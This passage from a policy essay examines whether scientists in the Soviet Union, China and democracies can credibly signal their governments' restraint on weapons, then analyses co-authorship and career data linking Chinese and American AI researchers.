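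The punishment came from He Jiankui's university and the state. The university dismissed him in January 2019. That December a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, fined him three million yuan, and gave two colleagues lighter sentences. Chinese ministries had forbidden pregnancies with edited embryos since 2003, but their rules carried no serious penalty. An amendment to the criminal law, in force since March 2021, made implanting an edited embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. The government's 2024 ethics guidelines again ruled out clinical use.

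Scientists in both countries thus set the norm and condemned its violation, while the Chinese state did nearly all the enforcing. The state had a strong reason to act, because one researcher had embarrassed it internationally. The Soviet biologists who worked on anthrax were in the opposite situation, because their own state was breaking the rule. He Jiankui's case shows that Chinese scientists will publicly condemn a colleague who acts without state authorisation, but not what they would do about a secret programme that the state had ordered.

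### What a jointly written text can prove

The Tianjin guidelines did not require Chinese or American biologists to give up any experiments, so the two groups could have agreed to them without sharing a norm of restraint. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of such a norm. It is better evidence that they could work together while relations between their governments were bad, and that both governments were content to let them.

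A joint text means more when it requires scientists to give up something they value. If Chinese and American researchers named a type of experiment that one side was good at and wanted to do, and that side stopped, the text would be evidence of restraint, not just courtesy. Drafts are useful because concessions show what each side was prepared to give up. The 2016 draft would have restricted scientists' freedom to publish some of their results, but the joint drafters removed that provision. Even if scientists did promise to give something up, those who work under state supervision might not be free to keep the promise.

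## Can scientists in authoritarian states commit themselves to restraint?

A scientist who signs a code of conduct makes a promise about his own work, and foreigners may also take his signature as a hint of what his government will do. How much they can learn from it depends on whether he may speak freely and refuse work that would break the promise, and whether outsiders can tell a sincere commitment from an instructed one. Under authoritarian rule, the answers are usually discouraging. However, a few scientists in such states have had their leaders' trust, which most of their freer colleagues lacked.

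### How Moscow prepared its delegates

Pugwash asked its participants to attend as individuals, though for the Soviet delegates this was hardly even an ideal. Kraft and Sachse think Pugwash's leaders knew the ideal was mostly unattainable but needed it to bring people together.

*Party, Peers, Publicity* (Lüscher 2020) uses Soviet records to describe how the Communist Party controlled Soviet participants in Pugwash. Party leaders approved the delegation to the first conference in 1957, which consisted of three scientists and Vladimir Pavlichenko. Pavlichenko was officially there to translate for the head of the delegation, the chemist Aleksandr Topchiev, but he also monitored the meeting for the KGB.

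For the second conference, at Lac Beauport in Quebec in 1958, the Soviet delegates received twelve pages of directives. They had to open with a statement that presented the government's proposals as their own, and to remind everyone of Sputnik, the satellite that had just shown what Soviet rockets could do. They also had to maintain that nuclear weapons endangered health but civilian nuclear installations did not. Soviet research on low doses of radiation had barely begun, so the party was dictating the answer to an open scientific question. An epistemic community in Haas's sense needs shared tests of validity, and delegates can't apply them honestly if they have been told what to conclude.

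The public statement on the Moscow conference of 1960 described a "cordial and constructive atmosphere". In the report it had to make to its superiors, the Soviet delegation said it had argued with the Americans from the start, and accused Paul Doty in particular of provoking disputes. Neither account is very reliable, since the organisers wanted the conference to look harmonious and the delegates wanted to look loyal. Lüscher adds that little evidence survives of informal conversations, in which a delegate might have departed from his instructions.

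The party could also organize mass displays of agreement. In August 1957 it ordered officials to collect signatures for a statement supporting a nuclear test halt without inspections, and 198 Soviet scientists signed. About three weeks later more than 2,000 scientists and scholars met in Moscow to discuss banning nuclear weapons, and the Nobel laureate Nikolai Semenov told them that the government shared their view. Many probably agreed with him, but nobody abroad could have known how many.

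The delegates followed their government on other subjects too. For the third conference, in Austria in September 1958, they had directives to get the participants to condemn American and British operations in the Middle East. In May 1960 Topchiev wrote to Western colleagues to protest against the American U-2 flight over Soviet territory. He was less forthcoming about Soviet actions. When Bertrand Russell asked him in October 1956 about the uprising in Hungary, he replied that he could hardly give a correct account, because he had no Soviet newspapers with him and the English ones contradicted each other.

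### Sakharov and the price of dissent

Andrei Sakharov had influence while the state trusted him. Lüscher partly credits his initiative for the Soviet Union's unilateral halt to nuclear tests in March 1958, although Khrushchev resumed testing six months later. Sakharov later became a dissident, and wrote to Pugwash in 1975 and 1982 to complain about the Soviet delegates. In the second letter he called them "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic bureaucratic machine", according to *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a paper for a 2026 meeting of historians of science. He also wanted scientists to judge both superpowers by the same standards and to defend persecuted colleagues.

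By 1982 Sakharov was living under guard in Gorky. His letter never reached the Pugwash anniversary meeting in Canada and arrived in the West only months later. He had good reason to be angry with colleagues who had kept their positions, but his description fits the directives of the 1950s well. Other Soviet scientists could see that even a designer of the hydrogen bomb might spend seven years in exile for speaking out.

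Much less evidence survives about refusing work, as the history of Biopreparat showed. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa left the Soviet bomb project in 1945 after clashing with Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who ran it, largely over Beria's management. He lost his institute the following year, but by 1960 he had it back and was a delegate at the Moscow conference. A world-famous physicist could refuse and recover, though he lost years of work, but his case is a poor guide to what would have happened to a junior chemist.

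A party committee inside CAST, China's federation of scientific societies, directs the organisation. The government has also decided when Chinese scientists could meet foreigners, and on what terms. In 1963 the US National Academy of Sciences tried to resume the cooperation that had stopped in 1949, but little came of it until President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972 (Hecker 2026). For the rest of the decade the Chinese government preferred to deal with private American organisations rather than federal agencies, according to Zuoyue Wang's *Controlled Exchanges* (2019). It wanted official contacts to wait until Washington recognised Beijing instead of Taiwan. Chinese physicists who met Americans in those years were probably glad to do so, but they were also carrying out government policy.

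### Why trusted scientists can be useful

Victor Weisskopf, an American physicist who attended Pugwash conferences, agreed that Soviet delegates always represented their government. He thought this was mostly an advantage, because it meant the delegates were close to power. On this view, foreigners who talk only to dissidents will hear the truth but won't reach anyone who can act on it.

At Lac Beauport, Leo Szilard suggested that a small group of American and Soviet scientists meet unofficially to discuss disarmament. Topchiev and two leaders of the Soviet nuclear programme took the idea to Khrushchev, and the party leadership approved it on 17 June 1958, about two months after the conference. The meeting took place in late 1960 and grew into the study group that later discussed missile defence. Topchiev also influenced what his leaders learned. In 1959 he sent the Central Committee a paper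 in which Szilard defended a balance of terror, but warned that it amounted to a "cynical price list of cities". He advised against publishing it because he did not want to criticise Szilard in print and lose a useful contact.

Evgenii Velikhov had even better access. Roald Sagdeev recalls in Peace Magazine that Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader from 1982 to 1984, helped bring Velikhov into working groups that advised the Politburo. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, Velikhov claims that he helped persuade the military commander Sergei Akhromeyev to support a halt in testing anti-satellite weapons. Andropov announced the halt in August 1983. It was a concession, because the Soviet Union already had such weapons. The Reagan administration did not reciprocate, but Congress later cut off money for American tests. The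 claim that Velikhov's role was decisive rests on his own account.

Americans who met him knew little about his position. He testified at a US Senate forum on nuclear winter and criticised space weapons in the Washington Post in June 1984 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). In *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART3* (Kurokawa and von Hippel, 2021), Frank von Hippel remembers that he and his colleagues hoped the Soviet scientists were influential, "but we didn't know". They had never heard of Gorbachev, and they learned that Velikhov and Sagdeev had been advising him only after he took power in March 1985.

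In slides for a celebration of Sagdeev's eightieth birthday, von Hippel (2013) credits Sagdeev and his colleagues with helping to dissuade Gorbachev from building a Soviet version of SDI, Reagan's missile defence programme. A birthday tribute is likely to be generous, but the claim is consistent with what Sagdeev and his colleague Velikhov said in public. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Soviets Promise Stiff Response to 'Star Wars'" describes a 1985 press conference at which the two appeared beside a general. Velikhov announced that the Soviet Union would not join in "adventures" like SDI and that its countermeasures would be far more cost-effective. Reporters there could not have known whether he had helped to write this policy or was only reciting it, though he may well have helped.

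In *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, Zubok cites a minister who attended a 1987 meeting on SDI and recalled that Gorbachev wasn't interested in the technical details of missiles. If so, the scientists' detailed studies may have mattered less to him than they believed. But a leader who doesn't follow the technical argument also depends more on advisers he trusts, so the scientists could still have influenced him.

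Trusted scientists could also be slower than a dissident to abandon a government position. Gorbachev refused to cut nuclear arsenals unless the United States accepted limits on SDI. At a Moscow forum in February 1987, Sakharov, who had just returned from Gorky, argued that SDI would never work well enough to matter and that the Soviet Union should drop the condition. In Time's *Of Arms and Reforms*, he recalls that Velikhov and Andrei Kokoshin, another leader of the Committee of Soviet Scientists, argued at length against some of his ideas. Physics Today reports that the Soviet leadership adopted Sakharov's view two weeks later. The leadership was probably moving that way already, since two weeks is little time for one speech to change a superpower's negotiating position. Still, Velikhov was opposing a man whose conclusion his government was about to accept. He may have believed in the old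 position, or had to defend it until someone told him it had changed.

### Chinese weapons scientists and the test ban

In May 1988 the American physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who was advising China on a particle collider, went to Beijing hoping to start talks on nuclear arms control like those the American academy already held with Soviet scientists. In his diary, which Wang quotes, Panofsky called the people he was about to meet "a somewhat frightening list". Several worked directly on nuclear weapons. Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of the Chinese weapons project, was on the list but did not come. Panofsky thought the meeting "went extremely well".

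In March 1993 the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had put seismometers in Kazakhstan, proposed talks on ending nuclear tests to Hu Side, deputy director of China's main weapons laboratory. He agreed, and an American delegation was in Beijing by June, according to a memorandum by two of its members, *Test Ban Discussions in Beijing, June 1-4, 1993* (Paine and Norris 1993). China exploded another nuclear device that October and did not suspend testing until July 1996. It signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, in September 1996, but neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

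Wang suggests that the dialogue Panofsky started may have helped convince the Chinese authorities to sign. Only scientists at the weapons laboratories could judge how many more tests China needed and what it would lose by stopping, so a leader is unlikely to have signed without asking them. This also makes Wang's suggestion hard to test, because the leaders would have consulted the same scientists even if no American had ever come to Beijing.

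In *Learning Versus Adaptation*, a January 1996 article on Chinese arms control policy, the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston rightly asked whether China had learned or only adapted. A government has learned if it comes to see its own security differently, for instance by deciding that an arms race would leave it less safe. It has adapted if it keeps the same aims but finds that cooperation now serves them better. A government that has only adapted should be more likely to go back on a promise when circumstances change.

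China's behaviour in 1996 looks more like adaptation than learning. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a study sympathetic to Beijing that Stanford University published, gives two reasons why China suspended nuclear testing. China wanted others to believe that it would sign the treaty on time, and to show that it would "adapt itself to the world trend" towards cooperation and arms reduction. Both reasons concern how other countries saw China. The study's wording proves little by itself, though, and scientists in the weapons programme may have learned something that the leadership had not.

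Stopping nuclear tests was still a sacrifice, and a larger one for Chinese weapons designers than for American ones. Union of Concerned Scientists' *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests* points out that each extra test teaches designers less than the one before, and China had carried out about 45 tests while the United States had carried out more than 1,000. It is uncertain whether China has kept to the halt. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that in February 2026 an American official accused China of conducting a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and preparing for more. An accusation from a rival government isn't proof, but if it is true, it supports the view that China only adapted.

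### What a scientist's assurance is worth

Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is restraining itself, and a scientist from the rival state says that it is. The more likely the scientist would be to say this even if it were false, the less the government should change its estimate.

If he would say it 90 percent of the time when it is true and 80 percent of the time when it is false, then:

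- the chance that it is true and he says it is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
- the chance that it is false and he says it anyway is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40
- the chance that it is true, given that he has said it, is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53 percent

If he would say it only 20 percent of the time when it is false, the probability that it is true is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82 percent. In the earlier arms race model, a government holds back only if it puts the chance of its rival's restraint at two-thirds or more. The second scientist's assurance meets that threshold, while the first's is nearly useless. A scientist who would give the assurance 90 percent of the time when it is true can give it no more than 45 percent of the time when it is false if the government is to reach the threshold.

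The calculation is the same whether or not he would be lying. Even an honest denial from a Soviet official who had never heard of Biopreparat was worth very little.

Adding more scientists helps less than one might think. Six scientists of the first kind would raise the government's confidence just past two-thirds, but only if each decided independently. If one office told them all what to say, they would count as a single witness. The same would be true of all 198 signatories of 1957 if they had signed only because the party ordered them to.

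Silence can be more informative than an assurance. The first scientist fails to give the assurance 10 percent of the time when it is true and 20 percent of the time when it is false, so if he avoids the subject, the government should lower its estimate from 50 to 33 percent. That is a much larger change than his assurance justified. Foreigners who talk to official delegates should therefore note what the delegates decline to say.

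Scientists whom a leader trusts are often poor witnesses to what he is doing, because he is unlikely to keep trusting people who might expose him. They can still be the best people to persuade him. Velikhov's assurances in 1984 would have been weak evidence of Soviet intentions, but he was the right person for an American to approach with the case against space weapons.

### Scientists in democracies

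American and British scientists have faced similar limits. In 1949 a committee under Robert Oppenheimer advised the US government against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The government built it anyway, and revoked his security clearance in 1954. Wang notes that officials, in their case against him, questioned whether scientists should have any role in policy. Scientists with security clearances also risk prosecution if they reveal secrets, so an American who knew about a forbidden programme could not lawfully warn a Soviet colleague.

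Others were afraid of public opinion. The 1960 Moscow conference took place late partly because American scientists withdrew during the presidential campaign. According to Sachse, Jerome Wiesner explained to his Soviet colleagues that the Americans "might be attacked at home". She also reports that the British Foreign Office, once it decided Pugwash was useful, tried to influence who went and what they said. At technical talks in 1959 on detecting nuclear tests in space, Panofsky noticed that the Soviet scientists always considered verification easier than the Americans did. Each side's view was what its government wanted to hear, so the result was not very different from that of a twelve-page directive, though Panofsky had not been given one.

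Companies also restrict what their scientists can say. Until May 2024, when Vox reported on the practice, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. American export rules treat giving controlled technical information to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States, though they generally exempt published research. A company's scientists also have a financial interest in its reputation. If a scientist would vouch for the company's restraint 90 percent of the time when it was real and 60 percent of the time when it was not, his assurance would raise a listener's confidence in that restraint from 50 to 60 percent.

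Scientists usually risk less by refusing to take part in research in a democracy than in an authoritarian state. Joseph Rotblat left the American bomb project in 1944, and although security officers suspected him of spying, he went on to a long career in Britain. An engineer who leaves a laboratory in a democracy today may lose money and friends, but the state will not normally stop him from working elsewhere. However, his employer can replace him, so the work may continue without him.

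Most of these are differences of degree. Careers, secrecy and loyalty affect what scientists say in every country, and inside a secret weapons programme the two systems look much alike. But a democratic government has trouble silencing everyone at once, and that is a difference in kind. Nixon dissolved his science advisory committee in 1973 after growing tired of its members' dissent over missile defence. According to Wang, scientists like them then worked through private groups and the National Academy of Sciences, and some kept advising Henry Kissinger informally. Sakharov had no comparable organisation to go to, and no Soviet parliament would have cut off money for a weapon because he opposed it. A Senate investigation exposed the CIA's secret stock of toxins in 1975, whereas the world learned the scale of Biopreparat from defectors.

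An assurance from an American scientist is much more credible when many people outside government could contradict it than when only a few people with clearances know the facts. Even a truthful American scientist can't promise that the next president will agree with the current one.

### Making a commitment believable

A statement is more convincing if the speaker risks something by making it. Sakharov's letters were clearly sincere because he had so much to lose, but in exile in Gorky he could not know what the weapons laboratories were doing. A credible assurance of restraint requires both sincerity and knowledge. Authoritarian states tend to give secrets to people who have shown that they will keep them, so the scientists willing to speak openly tend not to know what the laboratories are doing.

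Sacrifices by the state are more useful evidence, though their timing can make them look larger than they are. A government that stops a programme it has just completed gives up less than one that stops halfway. Khrushchev announced a halt to Soviet nuclear tests in March 1958, just after finishing a series of explosions and when the Americans were about to begin one. China also kept testing until shortly before it signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty.

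Open data has the great advantage that nobody has to trust the person who provides it. Chinese weapons scientists at first revealed little about themselves. Reed's *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964-1996* describes five seemingly ordinary academics who attended a physics conference in New Mexico in 1989 and later turned out to be leading weapons designers. But the Chinese physicist Yang Fujia then arranged for American scientists and intelligence staff to visit nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities, including the test site at Lop Nur. AFSA's *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy* reports that what they learned about the depth and geology of the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese weapons more precisely. The hosts were surely acting with permission, but that doesn't matter much, because the geology was the same whether or not they were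 sincere.

Inspection works in the same way. SIPRI's panel guessed that a visit to a biological laboratory would have about an even chance of exposing hidden production. If such visits never raised false alarms, one that found nothing would raise a government's confidence that there was no hidden production from 50 percent to two-thirds, about as much as six independent scientists of the less reliable kind would. A second clean visit, if independent of the first, would raise it to 80 percent. Scientists from either side can design these checks and argue for them at home, as Velikhov did for the seismometers in Kazakhstan, but only a government can open the site to inspectors.

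## Publication and career data: how closely Chinese and American AI researchers are linked

Chinese and American AI researchers write thousands of papers together every year, and roughly a third of the leading AI researchers in the United States took their first degree in China. Soviet and American weapons scientists, by contrast, could not meet without their governments' permission. Outsiders can measure the contact between AI researchers from public papers and CVs, without relying on anyone's memory or sincerity. But these sources show only contact, which is the first step towards joint restraint.

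### What papers and CVs measure

Co-authorship is the simplest of three common measures. Analysts use the institutional addresses listed on papers in a database to count those with at least one author in each country. Because this measure is based on workplace rather than nationality, a paper by a Chinese citizen at Stanford and a colleague in Shanghai counts as joint, but a paper by the same person and American colleagues at Stanford does not.

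Data on where researchers trained comes from CVs. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute that closed in 2025, looked up authors of papers at the NeurIPS conference on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources. According to its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, it recorded where each author had earned their first and graduate degrees, where they currently worked, and where their employer had its headquarters. Such studies treat the country of the first degree as the country of origin. That is usually right, but it counts a Chinese student who left for Berkeley at eighteen as American.

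To measure movement between countries, researchers can compare where people earned their undergraduate degrees with where they work now, or follow the same people for years. The comparison takes less work but can miss moves in between. Someone who left Beijing for a doctorate in Pittsburgh and then went home looks the same as someone who never left, unless the study also records where people earned their graduate degrees.

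Names and employers can mislead too. In late 2025, a researcher named Yao Shunyu left the American AI company Anthropic for Google (Metz and Tan, 2025, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*). Another Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent (이, *구글 17년 연구자·오픈AI 핵심 인재도 중국으로… 中의 AI 인재 ‘귀환 가속’*). A program that matched researchers by name alone could easily treat them as one person.

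### How joint papers can multiply while their share falls

The number of joint papers grows whenever the field grows, so analysts often adjust it for the size of the two countries' output. The Salton index divides the number of joint papers by the square root of the product of the two countries' totals. If 400 papers in a given year have an American author, 450 have a Chinese author, and 40 of these have both, the index is 40/√(400 × 450), or about 0.09. The index ranges from 0, when the countries write no papers together, to 1, when they write all of them together.

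Five years later, in the same invented field, American output has grown by half and Chinese output has tripled.

| | First year | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with an American author | 400 | 600 |
| Papers with a Chinese author | 450 | 1,350 |
| Papers with both | 40 | 72 |
| Joint papers as a share of American papers | 10% | 12% |
| Joint papers as a share of Chinese papers | 8.9% | 5.3% |
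| Salton index | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The number of joint papers has risen by 80 percent. American researchers are now more likely than before to have a Chinese co-author, but Chinese researchers are less likely to have an American one. One could accurately describe the two countries as growing closer or drifting apart, depending on the measure.

Something similar has happened across Chinese science as a whole. In a conference draft, *The Securitization of Science*, Wagner (2026) counts about 604,000 Chinese papers in 2018 and 1.31 million in 2025. The number with a foreign co-author rose from about 140,000 to 230,000, but their share fell from 23 to 18 percent because papers without one increased faster. Wagner rightly warns against reading the lower share as a withdrawal from international collaboration.

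### Co-authorship since 2010

American and Chinese researchers published 9,660 AI papers together in 2021, five times as many as in 2010, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI. The next most frequent pairing, the United States and Britain, produced 3,560. But *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites a rise in US-China papers of only 2.1 percent between 2020 and 2021, the smallest since 2010. Politics may have slowed the growth, but so may the pandemic, which had closed borders and cancelled conferences.

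The same paper finds that the share of machine learning papers with authors from more than one country fell between 2020 and 2024, and links the decline to less collaboration between China and the United States. It also describes a significant contraction in the scale of cooperation. That description is too strong, because a falling share does not show that the number of joint papers fell, and growth of 2.1 percent is not a contraction.

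*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) covers 496,577 papers from selected journals and conferences between 1990 and 2021. The share of American papers with Chinese co-authors rose over the period, while the share of Chinese papers with American co-authors fell slightly after 2017. The invented example follows this pattern.

In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) apply a more demanding test to nearly two million AI papers from the same decades. Raw counts of joint papers overstate ties between countries that collaborate a lot. In 2021 Italy wrote 198 papers with France and Tunisia wrote 52, but France accounted for 15 percent of Tunisia's foreign collaborations and 5 percent of Italy's. Gallo and colleagues therefore calculate how many papers two countries would share if collaborations were random, given how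 many foreign collaborations and partner countries each has. They subtract this expected number from the real one and divide the difference by how much the number typically varies when collaborations are random. They count a result above 2 as a strong tie.

By this test, the United States and China have been drifting apart since the 2000s. Their researchers wrote more papers together, but the number fell further below what the two countries' other collaborations would predict. Both countries publish so much that the predicted number is very high, so they can fall short of it and still produce more joint papers than any other pair. The gap opened long before the recent disputes over technology, so those cannot be its only cause.

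All these detailed figures for China and the United States stop in 2021, before ChatGPT. Wagner's data are the most useful for later years, although they combine all of China's foreign partners. Computer science was among the fields whose international share fell least after 2018, by 3 to 6 percentage points, while psychology, nursing and similar fields lost 8 to 24. American rules on research security target computer science in particular, so if they were driving the decline, its share should have fallen more than most. Wagner thinks researchers kept the ties they valued most and adapted to the rules. But Chinese computer scientists could also have replaced American partners with Australian or Singaporean ones, which would leave the total unchanged.

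In a preliminary test, Wagner also found that security-related words had become less common in the titles and abstracts of Chinese computer science papers but more common in the field worldwide. If researchers are choosing harmless-sounding titles, searches for joint work on sensitive topics will miss some of it.

American companies also write papers with Chinese organisations. Metz and Tan report that alphaXiv, a company that helps people follow AI research, counted at least 92 important papers since 2018 on which Microsoft shared credit with Chinese organisations, more than for any other company, and at least 28 for Meta. Apple, Google, Intel and Salesforce have also written widely read papers with Chinese partners. Microsoft has long run laboratories in China, so some of its joint papers may have come from two groups in the same city. Such a paper connects an American company with a Chinese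 university, but may not connect anyone in the United States with anyone in China.

Researchers have a professional reason to keep collaborating. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* draws the conclusion in its title from a study of more than 350,000 AI scientists. But strong groups attract foreign partners more easily, so collaboration probably doesn't explain all of the difference in impact.

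### Britain, Canada, Singapore and Europe

Gallo and colleagues find that other countries' ties to the two have changed in different ways. Britain and Germany, the third and fourth largest producers of AI papers, have moved closer to the United States and away from China. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel have moved closer to both. Singapore, South Korea, India, Poland and Taiwan have moved closer to China and away from the United States. The study measures change relative to chance, so a country in the last group may still work with Americans a great deal, as India does.

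The United States had strong ties with 46 countries in 2017–2021, compared with China's 17. The 17 include Hong Kong, which the study treats separately, so a paper by colleagues in Shenzhen and Hong Kong counts as an international collaboration.

The European countries that produce the most AI research work closely with smaller neighbours but not especially with each other, so Europe has no single network to join. In computer science more broadly, *The Impact of International Collaborations with Highly Publishing Countries in Computer Science* (2025) lists Australia, Canada, Japan and Singapore as China's leading partners outside the United States and the European Union.

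Researchers in Canada or France are therefore more likely than those in Britain to know people on both sides, which would help anyone assembling a small group for private talks. But a host does not need a balanced network. Britain persuaded both governments to sign the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, although its research had leaned towards the United States for two decades.

### Where leading researchers train and work

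MacroPolo sampled NeurIPS authors in 2019 and 2022. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang took over the project for Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. They published the 2025 results on 23 September 2026 in *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*. The 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors, and the study covers 10,280 of those authors, or 40 percent.

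| Share of sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took first degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The 2019 figures come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). For 2022 it gives 42 percent at American institutions and 28 percent at Chinese ones, which differs slightly from Carnegie China's figures. The difference is too small to change the overall trend.

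A more serious problem is that the conference has grown. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) reports that it accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 2,671 in 2022. The 2025 conference was about four times the size of the first one in the table. Some of the newcomers would not have counted as leading researchers in 2019, and the American share could have fallen without any drop in the number of Americans.

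The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers from 2025, with almost 4,000 authors. It found that 51 percent of authors had started out in China, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). Carnegie China's figure was 57 percent. With samples this large, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, so the two teams probably selected or classified authors differently. Both found that about half or more of the authors now come from China.

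The AI research workforce is more mixed in the United States than in China. About 35 percent of authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree, and about as many had an American one, according to La Nación's *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*, a Spanish version of The Economist's analysis. Around 95 percent of authors in China had trained there as undergraduates, judging by Carnegie China's percentages. The researchers who connect the two countries therefore mostly work in the United States.

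It is less clear whether the Chinese share in America is growing. Carnegie China reports a rise of four percentage points since 2022. But KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, citing the Paulson Institute, puts the 2022 figure at 38 percent, which would make The Economist's 35 percent a slight fall.

### What "30 to 1" means

For every researcher in Carnegie China's sample who earned a first degree in the United States and now works in China, 30 earned a first degree in China and now work in the United States. This 30 to 1 ratio is Carnegie China's most quoted number. In 2022 the ratio was 46 to 1.

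The 30-to-1 ratio compares the researchers in each country in 2025, whenever they arrived, but press reports have described it as a count of moves. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* says that for every 30 Chinese researchers working in the United States, one researcher "made the reverse move". The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) uses similar words. The mistake is easy to make because the study calls the ratio a balance of "talent flows". The ratio also leaves out Chinese researchers who studied in America and went home, because they took their first degree in China and work there.

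The study's percentages imply that about 1,800 authors with Chinese first degrees worked outside China. Even if all of them were in the United States, a ratio of 30 to 1 would mean only about 60 American-trained authors in China. MacroPolo's sample for 2022 was much smaller, so the fall from 46 to 30 could reflect a difference of only a few people.

Chinese researchers often have first-hand experience of American institutions, but the ratio shows that very few American-trained researchers have worked in Chinese laboratories. An American trying to judge whether a Chinese colleague can speak freely will therefore seldom have worked under the same conditions.

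### Who stays and who goes home

Sheehan and Zhuang tracked the 100 authors in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had taken their first degree in China and were then studying or working at American institutions. The full sample had 675 authors, from 175 randomly chosen papers. By 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones, and 3 were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and 6 were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts.

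With a sample of only 100 people, the true figure could be between about 79 and 92 percent by chance alone. The study also classified institutions by their headquarters, so a researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing could count as working for an American institution. Still, the result is consistent with broader data. *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026) cites official data showing that 83 percent of Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering in 2017–19 were still in the country in 2023. Among earlier groups, 85 to 95 percent had stayed.

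A study of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, seems to show the opposite. In June 2026 Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution updated their research on the company's authors, who by then numbered 356 across seven papers. Johnston and Zegart knew the affiliations of 271, of whom 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Depending on the careers of the other 85, the share among all 356 could be from 41 to 65 percent. Eighty authors had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, and most of them are now in China.

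The two studies are compatible because they sampled different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in America and found that few had left. Johnston and Zegart looked at researchers who wrote a Chinese company's papers, and these were bound to be mostly in China, however many of their classmates in America stayed abroad. The finding that most of the researchers with long American careers returned to China is therefore poor evidence about Chinese researchers in general. The study is better evidence that a company can reach the forefront of AI with many people who have never worked abroad.

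DeepSeek still has ties to American science. Nearly 30 percent of its authors with known affiliations had once been affiliated with an American institution, and as a group they had the most citations. Of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers, only ten are known to have worked solely at Chinese institutions.

More Chinese researchers may now be returning home. Three recruiters told the Financial Times that they had helped move more than 30 researchers from the United States to China in the year to April 2026, compared with fewer than ten the year before. Three recruiters are a small sample, and they have a reason to advertise a trend. The bigger change is probably among students who never leave China. A careers adviser at Tsinghua University said the share of its engineering graduates applying for American doctorates had fallen from about half before the pandemic to about a fifth.

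### Visas, suspicion and exit bans

Since 2020 a US presidential order has barred some Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that the US government links to the Chinese military. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long delays in renewing visas, searches of electronic devices at the border, and prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Metz and Tan report that some Chinese researchers are afraid to leave the United States in case officials do not let them back in.

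The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that Washington has also restricted joint research with Chinese organisations, especially in advanced AI. Simon and other analysts who oppose broad restrictions accept that technology theft is a real risk. But they argue that keeping Chinese researchers out harms the United States more than China, because it pushes talent elsewhere and gives China more reason to train its own.

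The Chinese government offers foreign scientists a special visa and generous grants, but it has also made it easier to stop its own citizens from leaving. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) describes Chinese rules that let the authorities bar citizens from leaving for months or years if they break export controls in ways that threaten the country's industrial or technological security. An AI engineer might reasonably worry that sharing knowledge could count as an export, and decline an invitation abroad even if nobody has forbidden the trip.

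Researchers with colleagues and family in both countries are best placed to carry a proposal from one to the other, but they are also the ones both governments are most likely to suspect. A Chinese-born professor in California who proposed a joint limit on AI might have to convince American officials that he was not working for Beijing, while worrying about his next trip to China.

The newest American restrictions may hardly show in the data yet, because many researchers who published at NeurIPS in 2025 chose where to study years earlier. If fewer students leave China now, the number of experienced researchers with ties to both countries will fall gradually over the next decade or two.

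### What closed laboratories hide

Researchers at a company that keeps its methods secret can drop out of a sample of conference authors even while they are doing the most advanced work in the field. Suppose each country has 1,000 leading researchers and all of them publish. If 300 of the Americans then join laboratories that keep their work secret, the American share of authors falls from 50 to 41 percent, even though nobody has moved to another country. This could explain some of the fall in the American share at NeurIPS since 2019.

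Secrecy affects co-authorship data more directly. An engineer at a secretive American company cannot publish the company's methods with a friend at Tsinghua, even if the two talk often. Outsiders know so much about DeepSeek's staff because the company published papers that named them.

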